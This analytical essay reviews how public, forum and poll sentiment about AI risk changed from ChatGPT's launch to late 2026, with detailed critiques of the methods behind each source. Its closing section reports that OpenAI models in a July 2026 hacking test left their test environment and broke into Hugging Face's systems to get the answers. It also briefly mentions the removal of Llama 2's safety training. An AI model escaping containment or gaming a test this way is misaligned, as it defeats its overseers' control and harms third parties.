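The turn against GPT-5 also appears in a larger collection of posts. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) gathered 668,063 posts from 20 forums about AI products, written between October 2022 and December 2025. A language model classified each post that mentioned a single AI system as positive, neutral or negative about it. The model's F1 score was 0.82 on 150 posts that three people had also labelled. Among posts about OpenAI's systems, the negative share rose from about 27% in late 2022 to 46% in late 2025. The positive share hardly changed, so negative posts mostly replaced neutral ones.

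For each release, the researchers compared the weeks before it with the weeks after, using 46 days on each side for OpenAI.

| Release | Change in positive share | Change in negative share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | −0.9 points | −3.6 points |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | −1.8 points | +1.6 points |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | −3.5 points | +10.3 points |
| GPT-5.1, November 2025 | +3.1 points | −4.3 points |

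The shifts for GPT-4o are small enough to be due to chance. GPT-5 produced the worst reaction of any OpenAI release after ChatGPT, and GPT-5.1 partly reversed it. These results do not independently confirm what Dai and colleagues found, because 86% of the posts about OpenAI came from r/ChatGPT, so the two studies share much of their data.

After GPT-5, the themes that grew most were declining performance, disappointment after hype, unwanted version changes and removed features, so the souring does not mean that people became more afraid of AI. A theme that the software named "Trust & Safety Concerns" shrank by 5.8 points after GPT-4o and by 3.3 points after GPT-5. Other complaints may have crowded it out. The method also scored each post only against the themes found in the same batch of about a thousand posts, so a theme could shrink because fewer of the later batches happened to produce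 it.

Comparison with other companies also suggests that sentiment depends on the products. Between late 2023 and late 2025, negative posts about Anthropic's models fell from 49% to 27%, while positive ones rose from about 20% to 35%. Rahimzadeh and colleagues connect the most favorable of those reactions, to Claude 4, with the coding tool that Anthropic made generally available at the same time. Of all large releases, DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025 was followed by the sharpest negative shift, when many new users got error messages. Sentiment scores therefore mostly reflect how well the service works for its users, since a growing dread of AI should have lowered the scores of every company's models, including Anthropic's.

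### The missing "before"

Dai and colleagues' earliest figures for r/ChatGPT come from January 2023, because the forum has no posts from before ChatGPT's launch and they discarded its first month as a settling-in period. ChatGPT was new then, and people were unusually keen to speculate about it. Predictions about future AI may have fallen from 5.6% to 1.7% because interest dropped below its 2021 level, or because it returned to that level after a burst of excitement. The forum's posts alone don't show which happened. They also come largely from people who chose to use ChatGPT, and leave out people whose worries kept them away from it.

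Rahimzadeh and colleagues do have some posts from before the launch, written in other forums. For GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, the share of negative posts rose by 19.7 percentage points and the share of positive posts by 6.5. People apparently became less neutral once they could try the system. But the comparison has 3,535 later posts and only 47 earlier ones, so each earlier post makes up about two percentage points of the earlier total. Those 47 posts also came from people who were discussing OpenAI's models before most of the public had heard of them.

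## LessWrong and Hacker News as comparisons

Lay communities' talk about AI risk may have changed after ChatGPT because their members had known little about AI, perhaps having only vague ideas from films, until a real system gave them something definite to worry about. LessWrong is a useful check on this explanation because its members had detailed theories of AI catastrophe long before the launch. If they also shifted their attention to existing systems, as many Reddit users did, ignorance can't be the whole explanation. Hacker News is a weaker check because its many programmers did not necessarily know the arguments about AI risk.

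### Abstract and tangible risk

*From Paperclips to Bombs*, a study published on LessWrong, compares the forum's posts from the year before ChatGPT's launch with those from the year after. The researchers collected posts tagged for AI risk and alignment and classified 884 of them. The writers differed from typical internet users. In the forum's 2023 survey, 56.5% of respondents worked in computing, and moderators review every newcomer's first contribution.

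The researchers used a topic model to sort the posts and comments into 108 topics. They picked two whose activity seemed to change around the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, read 20 of the most popular texts in them, and then studied six posts closely. They concluded that LessWrong users discussed two kinds of danger.

Abstract risk comes from a future AI, typically a superintelligence, that destroys humanity through its own actions. One post in the study describes a very pure form of the goal-pursuer. It argues that a plan picked at random from those that would achieve a superhumanly ambitious technological goal would almost certainly kill everyone if carried out. Its author says explicitly that the danger has nothing to do with self-awareness.

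Tangible risk comes from people who misuse systems that already exist. The researchers' example is a post whose authors reported using one graphics processor and less than $200 to remove the safety training from Llama 2, a language model anyone can download.

The two categories differ in when the harm happens and in who causes it. Neither is a good fit for a chatbot that manipulates its users today without anyone telling it to, or for a future dictator with an obedient superintelligence. A shift from abstract to tangible risk could therefore mean that people worried about nearer dangers, that they blamed humans more and machines less, or both.

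### How the posts were sorted

The researchers wrote 32 example sentences for each category. One abstract example is "Nanobots could disassemble all matter on Earth to create paperclips". One tangible example is "ChatGPT can be jailbroken to generate harmful content and bypass safety protocols", where "jailbroken" means tricked into ignoring its rules.

Software then compared the posts with these sentences by cosine similarity, the measure that Gefen and colleagues used for the word "trust". Each post got a score for each category:

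score = 0.7 × (similarity to the closest example) + 0.3 × (average similarity to all 32)

Suppose a post has a similarity of 0.50 to the closest tangible sentence and 0.20 to the tangible sentences on average. Its tangible score is 0.7 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.41. If its abstract score is 0.35, the post counts as tangible, and its "tangible lean" is the difference, 0.06.

To check the method, three people independently classified 40 of the posts, then discussed them until they agreed. The software's classifications matched theirs for 34 posts (85%). Before the discussion, pairs of coders had agreed only 80% of the time, mostly because many posts dealt with both kinds of risk. The software therefore did about as well as anyone could expect, but with only 40 posts tested, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere between about 71% and 93%.

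### What changed on LessWrong

The share of tangible posts rose from 28.5% in the year before ChatGPT's launch to 39.5% in the year after. Abstract posts remained the majority, and their number may have grown, because the topic used to define that category also spiked after the launch.

For their "error-corrected" analysis, the researchers dropped posts with a winning score below 0.35, which left 55% of the data, and compared the average tangible lean before and after. They report the change as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the individual values. For ChatGPT, *d* was 0.41. If the scores in both periods follow a bell curve, a random post from after the launch would lean more towards tangible risk than a random earlier one about 61% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. By the usual convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is medium,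 so this one is closer to small-to-medium, though the researchers call it medium-to-large.

For GPT-4, *d* was 0.29, which corresponds to about 58%. The data end on 30 November 2023, so more than eight of the twelve months after ChatGPT's launch also came after GPT-4. Because the two comparisons share most of their posts, the GPT-4 result isn't an additional shift on top of the one after ChatGPT, and the difference between 0.41 for ChatGPT and 0.29 for GPT-4 is weak evidence that ChatGPT mattered more.

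The researchers' monthly graph also shows the tangible lean rising before ChatGPT came out, which they attribute to monthly averaging. That is plausible if the rise is just the line connecting November's average to December's. But averaging would not explain a high November average, since ChatGPT came out on the last day of that month.

### Could the example sentences cause the result?

At least one of the tangible example sentences discusses ChatGPT by name, which no LessWrong post from before the launch could do. A later post that mentions ChatGPT may resemble that sentence even if the post is about how such systems could lead to a superintelligence that kills everyone. The closest example makes up 70% of the score, so one such sentence can have a large effect.

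A small effect would be enough. The average tangible lean in the error-corrected analysis rose by only 0.044 on the scale from −1 to 1. If references to ChatGPT raised the similarity to the closest tangible sentence by an average of 0.06, the lean would rise by 0.7 × 0.06 = 0.042, almost the entire shift.

The same problem affects how the researchers arrived at the category. They based it on a topic whose typical words included "language", "llm" (large language model) and "actor", and they chose that topic partly because its activity changed around the two releases. A category based on posts about language models was likely to grow once more people were writing about them.

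Dropping the low-scoring posts doesn't solve this, since posts that closely match an example because they mention ChatGPT would remain. The evidence for the cut-off is also thin. The researchers noticed that half of the software's mistakes on the hand-coded posts had low scores, but that was only three posts out of six.

The human coders offer better protection, because they judged what a post was about and mostly agreed with the software. But with an error rate of 15%, the software could have wrongly labelled an extra one in nine of the later posts as tangible, which alone would produce a rise of 11 percentage points. The simplest test would be to replace "ChatGPT" and other product names with "an AI system" in both the examples and the posts, and run the analysis again. Hand-coding a few hundred posts without showing the coders any dates would be a better test.

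Some of the shift is probably real. Before 2023, LessWrong users had fewer capable systems to test for misuse, and a demonstration like the one with Llama 2 was something new to write about. This suggests that uninformed people weren't the only ones who needed a working chatbot before they started writing about different subjects. It doesn't show that Reddit users changed for the same reason. LessWrong users wrote more about jailbreaks and malware, while lay Reddit users mostly wrote about jobs and whether the chatbot worked.

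It is also unclear whether individual LessWrong users shifted their attention. The researchers argue that they did, because 94% of authors wrote about both kinds of risk when posts with low scores were included. But this can't mean 94% of all 454 authors, because that would take about 427 posts about tangible risks, and the software found fewer than 350. The researchers may have left out people who posted only once, or counted a post under both categories if it slightly resembled both. Among the most clearly classified posts, the overlap was only 2.3%. Even a high overlap would not show that the same people wrote differently before and after ChatGPT's launch.

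### When AI took over Hacker News

The available counts for Hacker News are hobby projects that measure how much people talk about AI or how negative they sound, not what they argue. For the best known, Zach Perkel, who works on AI at Fractal, had the language model GPT-5-mini analyse 24,910 posts that reached the site's top ten between January 2019 and 15 August 2025. According to FAUN.dev's *When Did AI Take Over Hacker News?*, the count shows that talk of AI took off after GPT-4, not ChatGPT.

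The quarterly numbers don't support such a precise date. Gizmodo's *The Moment the AI Hype Cycle Really Kicked In* (2025) gives 89 AI posts for the last quarter of 2022 and 174 for the first quarter of 2023. GPT-4 was available for only the last 18 days of the first quarter of 2023. If AI posts had continued at the old rate until its release, they would have had to fill more than half of the top ten every day for the rest of March. That is possible, but a rise that began with ChatGPT is more plausible.

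A monthly count also indicates that the rise in AI submissions to Hacker News began before GPT-4, though GPT-4 may well have accelerated it. In *How much of Hacker News is AI?*, beekthos (2026) counted new submissions with "AI" as a separate word in the title. Their share first exceeded 5% in February 2023, the month before GPT-4 was released. This probably understates the early reaction, because titles that mention only ChatGPT aren't counted.

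In beekthos's data, the share of new titles containing "AI" rose from 0.8% in January 2022 to 10.9% in 2025 and peaked at 15.9% in February 2026. In *How much of HN is AI?*, lcamtuf (2026) checked the top five stories of each day that month by hand and found at least one about AI on all but three days.

Some of the AI posts on Hacker News are promotion rather than debate. Since late 2022, the monthly number of "Show HN" posts, in which people present their own projects, has grown from 805 to 4,199, while total submissions grew by about a third. In 2026, 19.8% of "Show HN" titles mentioned AI, the highest share of any category. A programmer who announces an AI tool adds to the count of AI posts without expressing any view about the tool's dangers.

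Perkel's latest figure also needs caution. Gizmodo reports 337 AI posts for the third quarter of 2025, when the quarter was only half over. The collection contains about ten posts a day, so 337 would be more than 70% of the top posts in those weeks. Either the model applied a broad definition of AI, or the number is a projection for the full quarter.

### An index of pessimism

*Sixteen year trends in AI doom on HN* (easygenes, 2026) describes a Hacker News user's April Fools' attempt to measure AI pessimism on the site. A language model made more than 300,000 judgments, scoring top posts and their top comments back to 2010 for "disgruntled AI pessimism". By this measure, pessimism was at a record high in April 2026 and had been doubling every year since ChatGPT's launch.

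The project was partly a joke and partly a test of a hunch. easygenes is open about having already felt that the site had become overbearingly negative about AI. That doesn't make the result wrong, but whoever writes a model's instructions also decides what counts as pessimism. The announcement mentions no comparison with human readers, even though language models can mislabel texts in careful studies too.

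A bigger problem is that the index may largely measure how much people talk about AI. If it doubled every year from November 2022 to April 2026, it rose tenfold. Over a slightly longer period, from January 2022 to February 2026, the share of new titles containing "AI" grew about twentyfold. If the index adds up the pessimism in all top threads, including those unrelated to AI, it could have risen tenfold without the average AI thread becoming any gloomier. Dividing the total by the number of AI threads would fix this.

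Top posts may also differ in tone from the rest. In *65% of Hacker News Posts Have Negative Sentiment, and They Outperform*, Dubach found that negative posts across all subjects averaged 35.6 points, compared with 28 for all posts. An index based on popular posts will therefore tend to make the site look more negative than it is. This bias would create a trend by itself only if voters had come to favour negative posts more strongly over time.

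Dubach's study also shows how much sentiment results depend on the software. It classified nearly 65% of the sampled posts and comments as negative. Dubach allows that the classifier may be miscalibrated, although six different models all leaned negative. Yet FAUN.dev reports that 52% of the AI talk in Perkel's collection was positive. The models probably drew the line between criticism and negativity in different places, rather than AI being one of the better-liked subjects on Hacker News. For example, a post that politely asks whether anyone wants the future that AI companies promise could be classified as negative or not.

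The best evidence that Hacker News's mood toward AI worsened is Perkel's figures for 2025, which measure the share of AI posts that were negative and so don't rise just because there are more AI posts. Gizmodo reports that 27% of top AI posts were negative in the first quarter, 36% in the second and 42% in the third, the highest share since ChatGPT's launch. easygenes's index moves in the same direction. But the decline in mood came more than two years after the launch, so if these numbers are right, ChatGPT's arrival did not cause it.

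Like other sentiment scores, these figures don't distinguish between failure models. To find out whether programmers shifted from abstract to tangible risks, as LessWrong users apparently did, someone would have to categorize the comments by what the commenters say will go wrong.

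## Polls on concern about AI and on extinction

Polls are better evidence than online comments of whether worry about AI spread beyond the people who write about it, because pollsters choose whom to ask instead of hearing only from people who decided to comment. But polls measure at least three different things, which headline writers often conflate. General concern is unease about AI of any kind, including its effects on jobs or privacy. Worry about extinction is how worried people say they are that AI could end humanity. A stated probability is how likely they think that outcome is.

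How much people worry about extinction from AI can differ from how likely they think it is. Someone may think extinction very unlikely and still worry because it would be so bad, or think it fairly likely and hardly ever worry. Dreksler and colleagues similarly distinguish what people think about AI from how they feel about it, and add that neither translates directly into how people act.

### General concern

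The Pew Research Center runs the longest consistent American series of polls on concern about AI. It asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) reports the results of all six polls.

| Date | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
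| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

All but one percentage point of the rise came between December 2022 and August 2023. The June 2026 survey had 3,488 respondents and a margin of error of 1.8 points, so about 95 in 100 such samples would come within 1.8 points of the figure for the whole population. The margin for a difference between two surveys of that size is about 2.5 points. The 14-point jump far exceeds that margin, but none of the changes since 2023 do.

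Only Pew's November 2021 result predates ChatGPT, and that survey worded the question slightly differently, opening with a sentence that described AI as computer programs that learn human tasks. The next survey began on 12 December 2022, less than two weeks after the launch, and its result was almost the same, so the launch did not immediately alarm the public. Concern rose later either because people needed some months to try ChatGPT and hear about it, or because they were reacting to later events such as GPT-4 and the extinction statement. Pew has no result from spring 2023 that could help distinguish between these explanations.

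Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows that age groups have moved in opposite directions since 2023, even though the overall share of adults more concerned than excited about AI has stayed level. Among adults under 30, who started out the least concerned, the share rose from 29% in December 2022 to 42% in 2023 and 55% in 2026. Among people aged 50 to 64, it rose from 43% in December 2022 to 59% in 2023, then fell to 47% in 2026.

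Results from other general questions are less consistent. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 40% of Americans thought AI did more harm than good in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Pew's figures do not show this fall and rise, but the two organisations agree about young adults. In Gallup's surveys, the share of adults under 30 who saw more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. YouGov (2025), which polls people online, found that the share of Americans expecting AI to have negative effects on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025, while Pew's measure hardly changed.

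The Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes to the moral status of animals and AI, also surveyed Americans before and after ChatGPT's release. Its nationally representative AIMS survey had 3,500 respondents across its 2021 and 2023 waves (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024). According to the Sentience Institute (2023), Americans expected more harm from AI in 2023 than in 2021 and attributed more of a mind to it. This fits Pew's timing, though the change could have come at any point between the two waves.

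### Jobs

Worry about jobs contributes to general concern about AI. In June 2026, Pew found that 71% of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the country over the next 20 years, up from 64% in August 2024. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 61% to 73%. Gallup asked about the next ten years and found that the share was 79% in 2026, up from 73% a year earlier.

People are much less worried about their own jobs. In YouGov's surveys, 35% of American workers were concerned that they might lose their job or some of their hours to AI in both July 2023 and June 2025. The share who thought AI would reduce the number of jobs in their own industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey from that August, 62% of respondents thought AI would destroy more jobs than it created, but only 22% of those in work were very or fairly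 worried about their own jobs.

Reddit users who describe losing work to AI, or learning to use it, are writing about their own circumstances, while poll respondents who expect fewer jobs are usually predicting what will happen to other people.

### Extinction, before and after ChatGPT

Two pollsters asked about extinction in the same words before and after November 2022. In the United States, Monmouth University asked how worried people were that machines with AI "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race". In spring 2015, 44% were worried, including 16% who were very worried and 28% who were somewhat worried (Monmouth University Poll, 2015). By January 2023 the total had risen to 55%, with 25% very worried and 30% somewhat worried (Monmouth University Poll, 2023).

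The 11-point rise is probably real, because it is larger than the margin of error for the difference between the two polls. Both were telephone polls. The 2015 poll of 1,005 people had a margin of error of 3.1 points, and the 2023 poll of 805 people had a margin of 5.7 points. Taking the square root of the sum of their squares gives a margin of about 6.5 points for the difference. The 2015 margin does not account for the sample's design, and adjusting for this would bring the margin for the difference closer to 8 points.

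It is hard to say when worry increased, because the two polls are almost eight years apart. The second came only two months after ChatGPT's launch, when 40% of respondents had not heard of such products. The first came a few months after Hawking's and Musk's warnings had spread on Twitter, so it doesn't give a baseline from before the public argument about extinction. Worry rose 12 points among people aged 35 to 54 and among those 55 and over, but only 4 points among those aged 18 to 34. These subgroups are small, but if worry had come mainly from trying the chatbot, one would expect a larger increase among younger adults, who rely on computers most.

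Answers to Monmouth's other questions barely changed. The share who thought AI would do more harm than good to society went from 42% in 2015 to 41% in 2023, and the share who thought that thinking machines would hurt jobs and the economy went from 72% to 73%. Fear of extinction grew over the same years, but a poll with only the general question about harm and good would not have shown this.

The British evidence is closer to ChatGPT's launch. Since 2016, YouGov has asked Britons to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023) reports that 5% chose "robots/artificial intelligence" in 2016, 7% in February 2022 and 17% in the early summer of 2023. Sampling error can't explain the rise after February 2022, because the margin for the difference would be about 2 points for samples like the 1,747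 adults in one of its 2022 surveys (YouGov (2022)).

YouGov asked the question within days of the extinction statement, though, and answers to it change with the news. YouGov reported that 43% of Britons chose nuclear war in January 2022 and 61% did soon afterwards, once Russia had invaded Ukraine. The 10-point rise for AI came in the same week as headlines about extinction, so it may reflect what people had just read more than a settled belief. Britons were also no more likely than the year before to expect an extinction event in their lifetime, so apparently only their view of the possible cause had changed. In a separate question, only 17% said they first thought of AI's apocalyptic potential, while 52% first thought of everyday matters such as jobs.

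### YouGov's American question

YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Its first poll in the series, *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), surveyed 20,810 adults on 3 April 2023, after ChatGPT's release. The table combines respondents who were very concerned and somewhat concerned.

| Date | Very or somewhat concerned |
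|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |

The late 2024 figure comes from MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, which describes a survey of 1,110 adults with the same wording. The figure is clearly below the April 2023 level. The 6-point recovery between March and June 2025 is less certain, because it barely exceeds the margin of error for a difference between two surveys of about 1,100 people.

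Worry about extinction was as high in April 2023 as at any later date in the table. This was a few weeks after the release of GPT-4 and a much-publicised open letter calling for a pause in AI development, but before the extinction statement. By the end of 2024, fewer people said they were concerned, although AI systems had become far more capable. Pew's general measure stayed level over the same months.

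Liberals and conservatives then diverged. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026 among liberals, but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%. Both groups have access to the same chatbots, so this difference is hard to explain simply by people noticing what AI can do.

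### Naming AI without a prompt

A poll question that mentions AI and extinction together may suggest the connection to respondents. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that promotes public awareness of such risks, avoids this by asking Americans to list three events that could cause human extinction within the next 100 years, in order of probability. It counts anyone who writes "AI", "robots" or "computers" as aware of the risk, but not those who write only "technology".

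Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* puts public awareness of existential risk from AI at 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in the latest survey, after the summer of 2026. The first two figures also circulate unrounded, as 6.9% and 12.3%. The Observatory presents the surveys as its own, but secondary accounts differ on who ran them.

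Each survey had about 300 participants, so the early rise amounts to some 21 people in one sample and 37 in the other. Whether that could be luck depends on the standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would typically vary between pairs of samples:

√(0.069 × 0.931 / 300 + 0.123 × 0.877 / 300) ≈ 0.024

The margin of error is about twice that, or 4.7 points. The 5.4-point rise just exceeds this, and the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 point to about 10. If nothing had changed, a difference this large in either direction would turn up about one time in 40.

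By the same calculation, the later change from 12% to 15% is well within the margin of error, but the changes from 15% to 24% and from 24% to 34% both exceed it. The overall rise from 7% to 34% is too large to be due to chance. The evidence that more people now think of AI unprompted is therefore much stronger for 2025 and 2026 than for the months after ChatGPT's launch.

These calculations assume random samples, which the Observatory did not have because it recruited on Prolific, a website where people sign up to take paid surveys. It acknowledges that some participants don't take the questions seriously and some give contradictory answers. It says the 34% isn't "a very meaningful number" by itself, and relies instead on how the figure changes over time. That is reasonable as long as the kind of person who joins Prolific stays the same. If more of them have come to work with AI, or have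 already taken other surveys about its dangers, the trend would be partly due to a change in who was surveyed.

There is no poll result from before ChatGPT here either. The 7% figure is from the month after the launch, when the share could already have risen from a year earlier.

### How likely people think extinction is

The research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) pointed out that when people say how concerned they are, they could be reporting how probable they think extinction is, how terrible it would be, or how anxious they feel. In April 2023 it asked about probability and daily worry separately. It recruited American adults on Prolific, and 2,444 passed its checks. It then used a statistical model to estimate how people in each demographic group (by age, sex, education and so on) would answer, and weighted the estimates by each group's share of the US population.

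Most people thought extinction from AI was "not at all likely" or "only slightly likely" within both 10 and 50 years, and "not at all likely" was the most common answer. An estimated 9% thought it at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50. Older people were less inclined to think it at all likely.

In daily life, 72% worried little or not at all about the negative effects of AI, 21% worried a fair amount, and fewer than 10% worried a lot or more. Worry was more strongly associated with expecting AI to do net harm than with expecting extinction. Rethink Priorities suggests this may be because losing a job is easier to imagine than the end of humanity, or because people feel they can do something about job loss.

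Some respondents might hide a belief in extinction to avoid seeming unhinged. To check, the researchers asked respondents to estimate what share of Americans thought extinction within 10 years was at least moderately likely. The average guess was 18% and the median 13%, while only 9% of respondents said they thought this themselves. The gap could mean that some people hid their belief, but it could equally mean that respondents overestimated how worried others were.

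Unlike the questions above, a separate Rethink Priorities poll asked Americans for a p(doom), the probability a person gives to catastrophe, in this case extinction from AI by 2100. The most common answer was around 1%, while the median was about 15%, and either could be quoted as what the typical American believes. The gap means that many people gave figures far above 1%, though a person who answers 50% may mean only that they have no idea.

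### Wording, answer options and panels

In April 2023, three organisations asked Americans about AI and extinction in different ways. The first two rows below are from YouGov.

| What respondents said in April 2023 | Pollster | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | YouGov | 46% |
| AI is very or somewhat likely to end it, with no time limit | YouGov | 44% |
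| AI extinction is at least moderately likely within 50 years | Rethink Priorities | 22% |
| Named AI, unprompted, among three likely causes within 100 years | Existential Risk Observatory | 12% |
| AI extinction is at least moderately likely within 10 years | Rethink Priorities | 9% |
| Picked AI as the single most likely cause | Rethink Priorities | 4% |

In differently worded polls, the share of Americans who feared extinction from AI ranged from 4% to nearly half. The differences between the rows are larger than nearly every change over time in the polls above, so only results from questions with the same wording can show a trend.

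Small changes in wording had little effect on YouGov's results. Critics of its first April poll suspected that the preceding question had primed people by mentioning "profound risks to society and humanity". YouGov therefore ran a second poll without that introduction, in which respondents could also say that extinction by AI was impossible. The result was again 46%, with 10% choosing "impossible". YouGov also tried three wordings of a question about a six-month pause in some AI development, and support was 57%, 60% or 61%, depending on the wording.

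Naming a cause had a larger effect. When YouGov asked about the end of the human race without naming a cause, 43% were concerned. But 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it, although anyone who fears that should also fear the end of the human race. YouGov reported that in a survey in early 2026, 41% were concerned that "a technology" would cause it, slightly fewer than had been concerned about AI in particular the previous June. People seem to worry more about a vivid example than about the broader category it belongs to.

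Answer options can also affect poll results. In January 2023, Monmouth let people say that AI would do equal amounts of harm and good, and 46% chose that answer, while 9% expected more good and 41% more harm. Rethink Priorities offered more gradations three months later and got a more positive result, with 48% expecting more good, 31% more harm and 19% an even balance. Monmouth had also described AI as computers "being able to think for themselves", which may have made people picture something hostile. Rethink Priorities could not tell which difference was responsible.

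Questions that limit the number of choices have a flaw similar to the problem with share on Reddit. YouGov's August 2025 survey let respondents choose up to three likely causes of extinction, and 12% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans chose AI. This doesn't necessarily mean Democrats were less afraid of AI, because 56% of them chose climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans, which left them only two other choices.

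The polls also differ in who answers them. Monmouth drew a random national sample by telephone. Pew's panel mostly answers online, but for years Pew gave tablets and data plans to members who had no internet at home. YouGov and Prolific rely on people who volunteer to take surveys. YouGov corrects for this by weighting, which makes answers from under-represented groups count for more. In the August 2025 survey the weights ran from 0.052 to 5.115, so one person could count almost a hundred times as much as another. Weighting can fix the balance of ages or voters, but it can't correct for differences in attitude between people who volunteer for online surveys and people of the same age and politics who don't. Such differences are quite likely on a question about computers.

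The age figures suggest that this is more than a theoretical problem. In Monmouth's telephone poll of January 2023, older people were more worried about extinction (61% of those 55 and over, compared with 46% of those under 35). In YouGov's online poll less than three months later, younger people were more concerned (60% of adults under 30, compared with 30% of those 65 and over). The questions weren't identical, but it is hard to see why that would reverse the order. YouGov's younger respondents were also more concerned than older ones about an alien invasion ending humanity, and the gap was about as wide as for AI. Across all ages, 25% were at least somewhat concerned about aliens, and one in ten were at least somewhat concerned about all nine threats listed. Some people apparently say they are concerned about any threat a survey lists, and young people may be more likely to do this.

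In that poll, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Frequent users tend to be young, so this could reflect the same age pattern, but it does not support the idea that familiarity makes people less afraid. Even so, more weekly users in June 2025 expected AI to be good for society (51%) than bad (27%).

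### Polls since the summer of 2026

Pew's latest survey ended on 28 June 2026, before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, so its series does not yet cover the reaction to that summer's incidents or to AI researchers' warnings in September. Several other organisations polled Americans that month.

The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported on 16 September that about two thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. Two days later, Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) described a similar result from Politico, and the two articles may be about the same poll. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*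 (2026) reported that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in a poll of 18–21 September for The Economist.

The highest and most recent figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September. It found that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival, or 73% in all. This is not directly comparable with YouGov's 43% from June 2025, because "could potentially threaten" is a much weaker claim than YouGov's "will cause the end of the human race", and people can agree with it while expecting humanity to survive.

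Polls had also found high figures before that autumn. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a Yahoo News survey by YouGov from October 2025, nine months before the break-in became public, in which 53% of 1,770 adults thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. The Observatory's rise from 24% to 34% and the 19-point rise among liberals since 2023 are better evidence of a real increase, because the questions stayed the same. Neither isolates the effect of the summer, because the Observatory's previous survey was in December 2025 and the comparison among liberals spans three years.

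When Quinnipiac repeated a March question in September, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from before. The September poll also asked which worried people more, humans using AI to do harm or autonomous AI agents doing it. More people chose human misuse (52%) than the agents (33%), even though agents had caused the best-known incident of the summer.

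## Comment sections and social media after the AI incidents of 2026

The polls of September 2026 measured how worried Americans were after that summer's AI incidents, but mostly not how they explained them. Comments contain more of their reasoning. A collection of Reddit posts from the previous winter gives some idea of what people discussed as "AI safety" before the incidents.

### Reddit in early 2026

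An exploratory analysis gathered 7,178 Reddit posts written between 29 January and 1 March 2026, using 40 search terms such as "AI safety", "EU AI Act" and "AI replace jobs". The researcher removed posts from irrelevant communities by hand, leaving 6,374. Each post was then converted into a list of numbers, as is usual. One program shortened every list to ten numbers while keeping similar posts close together, and another looked for dense clusters of posts. This type of clustering determines the number of groups itself and can leave unusual posts ungrouped.

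The researcher reviewed the clusters and found 23 that made sense. They covered lost jobs, regulation, broken trust in AI companies, AI-generated content, technical safety, business adoption, and philosophical arguments about personhood and alignment. Some subjects were clearly bigger than others, but none dominated. The largest held about 10% of the posts, compared with about 4% each if all 23 had been the same size.

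These clusters only partly match the categories that AI safety researchers use. The project began from a suspicion that these researchers expect the public to think as they do, in terms of existential risk, misalignment (an AI pursuing something other than what people want) and loss of control. Some clusters did deal with technical safety and alignment, but many others were about work, spam or schools, where AI can harm people without escaping human control.

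The search terms explain some of this variety. A search for "AI replace jobs" will find posts about jobs, and a search for "EU AI Act" will find posts about European law, whether or not the people posting consider those topics part of AI safety. The timing also matters, because some of the distrust concerned GPT-4o, which was due to become unavailable to outside programs that February.

The researcher also scored the tone of each post with a sentiment classifier. The most negative clusters were about losing work to AI, AI-generated spam, distrust of particular companies, misuse in schools and the displacement of artists. Posts about business adoption, national progress in AI and regulation were close to neutral or slightly positive. The researcher concluded that Reddit users' most pressing concerns were immediate and not mainly existential. That may be right, but tone is weak evidence for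 it, since someone can write more angrily about spam than about extinction without considering spam the more pressing concern.

Posts on the same subject also framed it differently. Some posts about work predicted that AI would replace labour across the economy, while others complained about hiring and CVs. The researcher labelled the framing first, then compared those labels with ones from a language model that had not seen them, and settled the disagreements.

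### Arguments about the Hugging Face break-in

During a test of hacking skills in July 2026, OpenAI models left their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to get the answers. OpenAI (2026) said the models were "hyperfocused" on solving the test.

According to the newsletter Contraptions, some people described the event as an early outbreak of machine civilisation, in which AI agents had found one another and formed institutions. Others saw an ordinary security failure, with badly isolated software and an irresponsible test. People could support either account with the same records, which included more than 70,000 messages and files.

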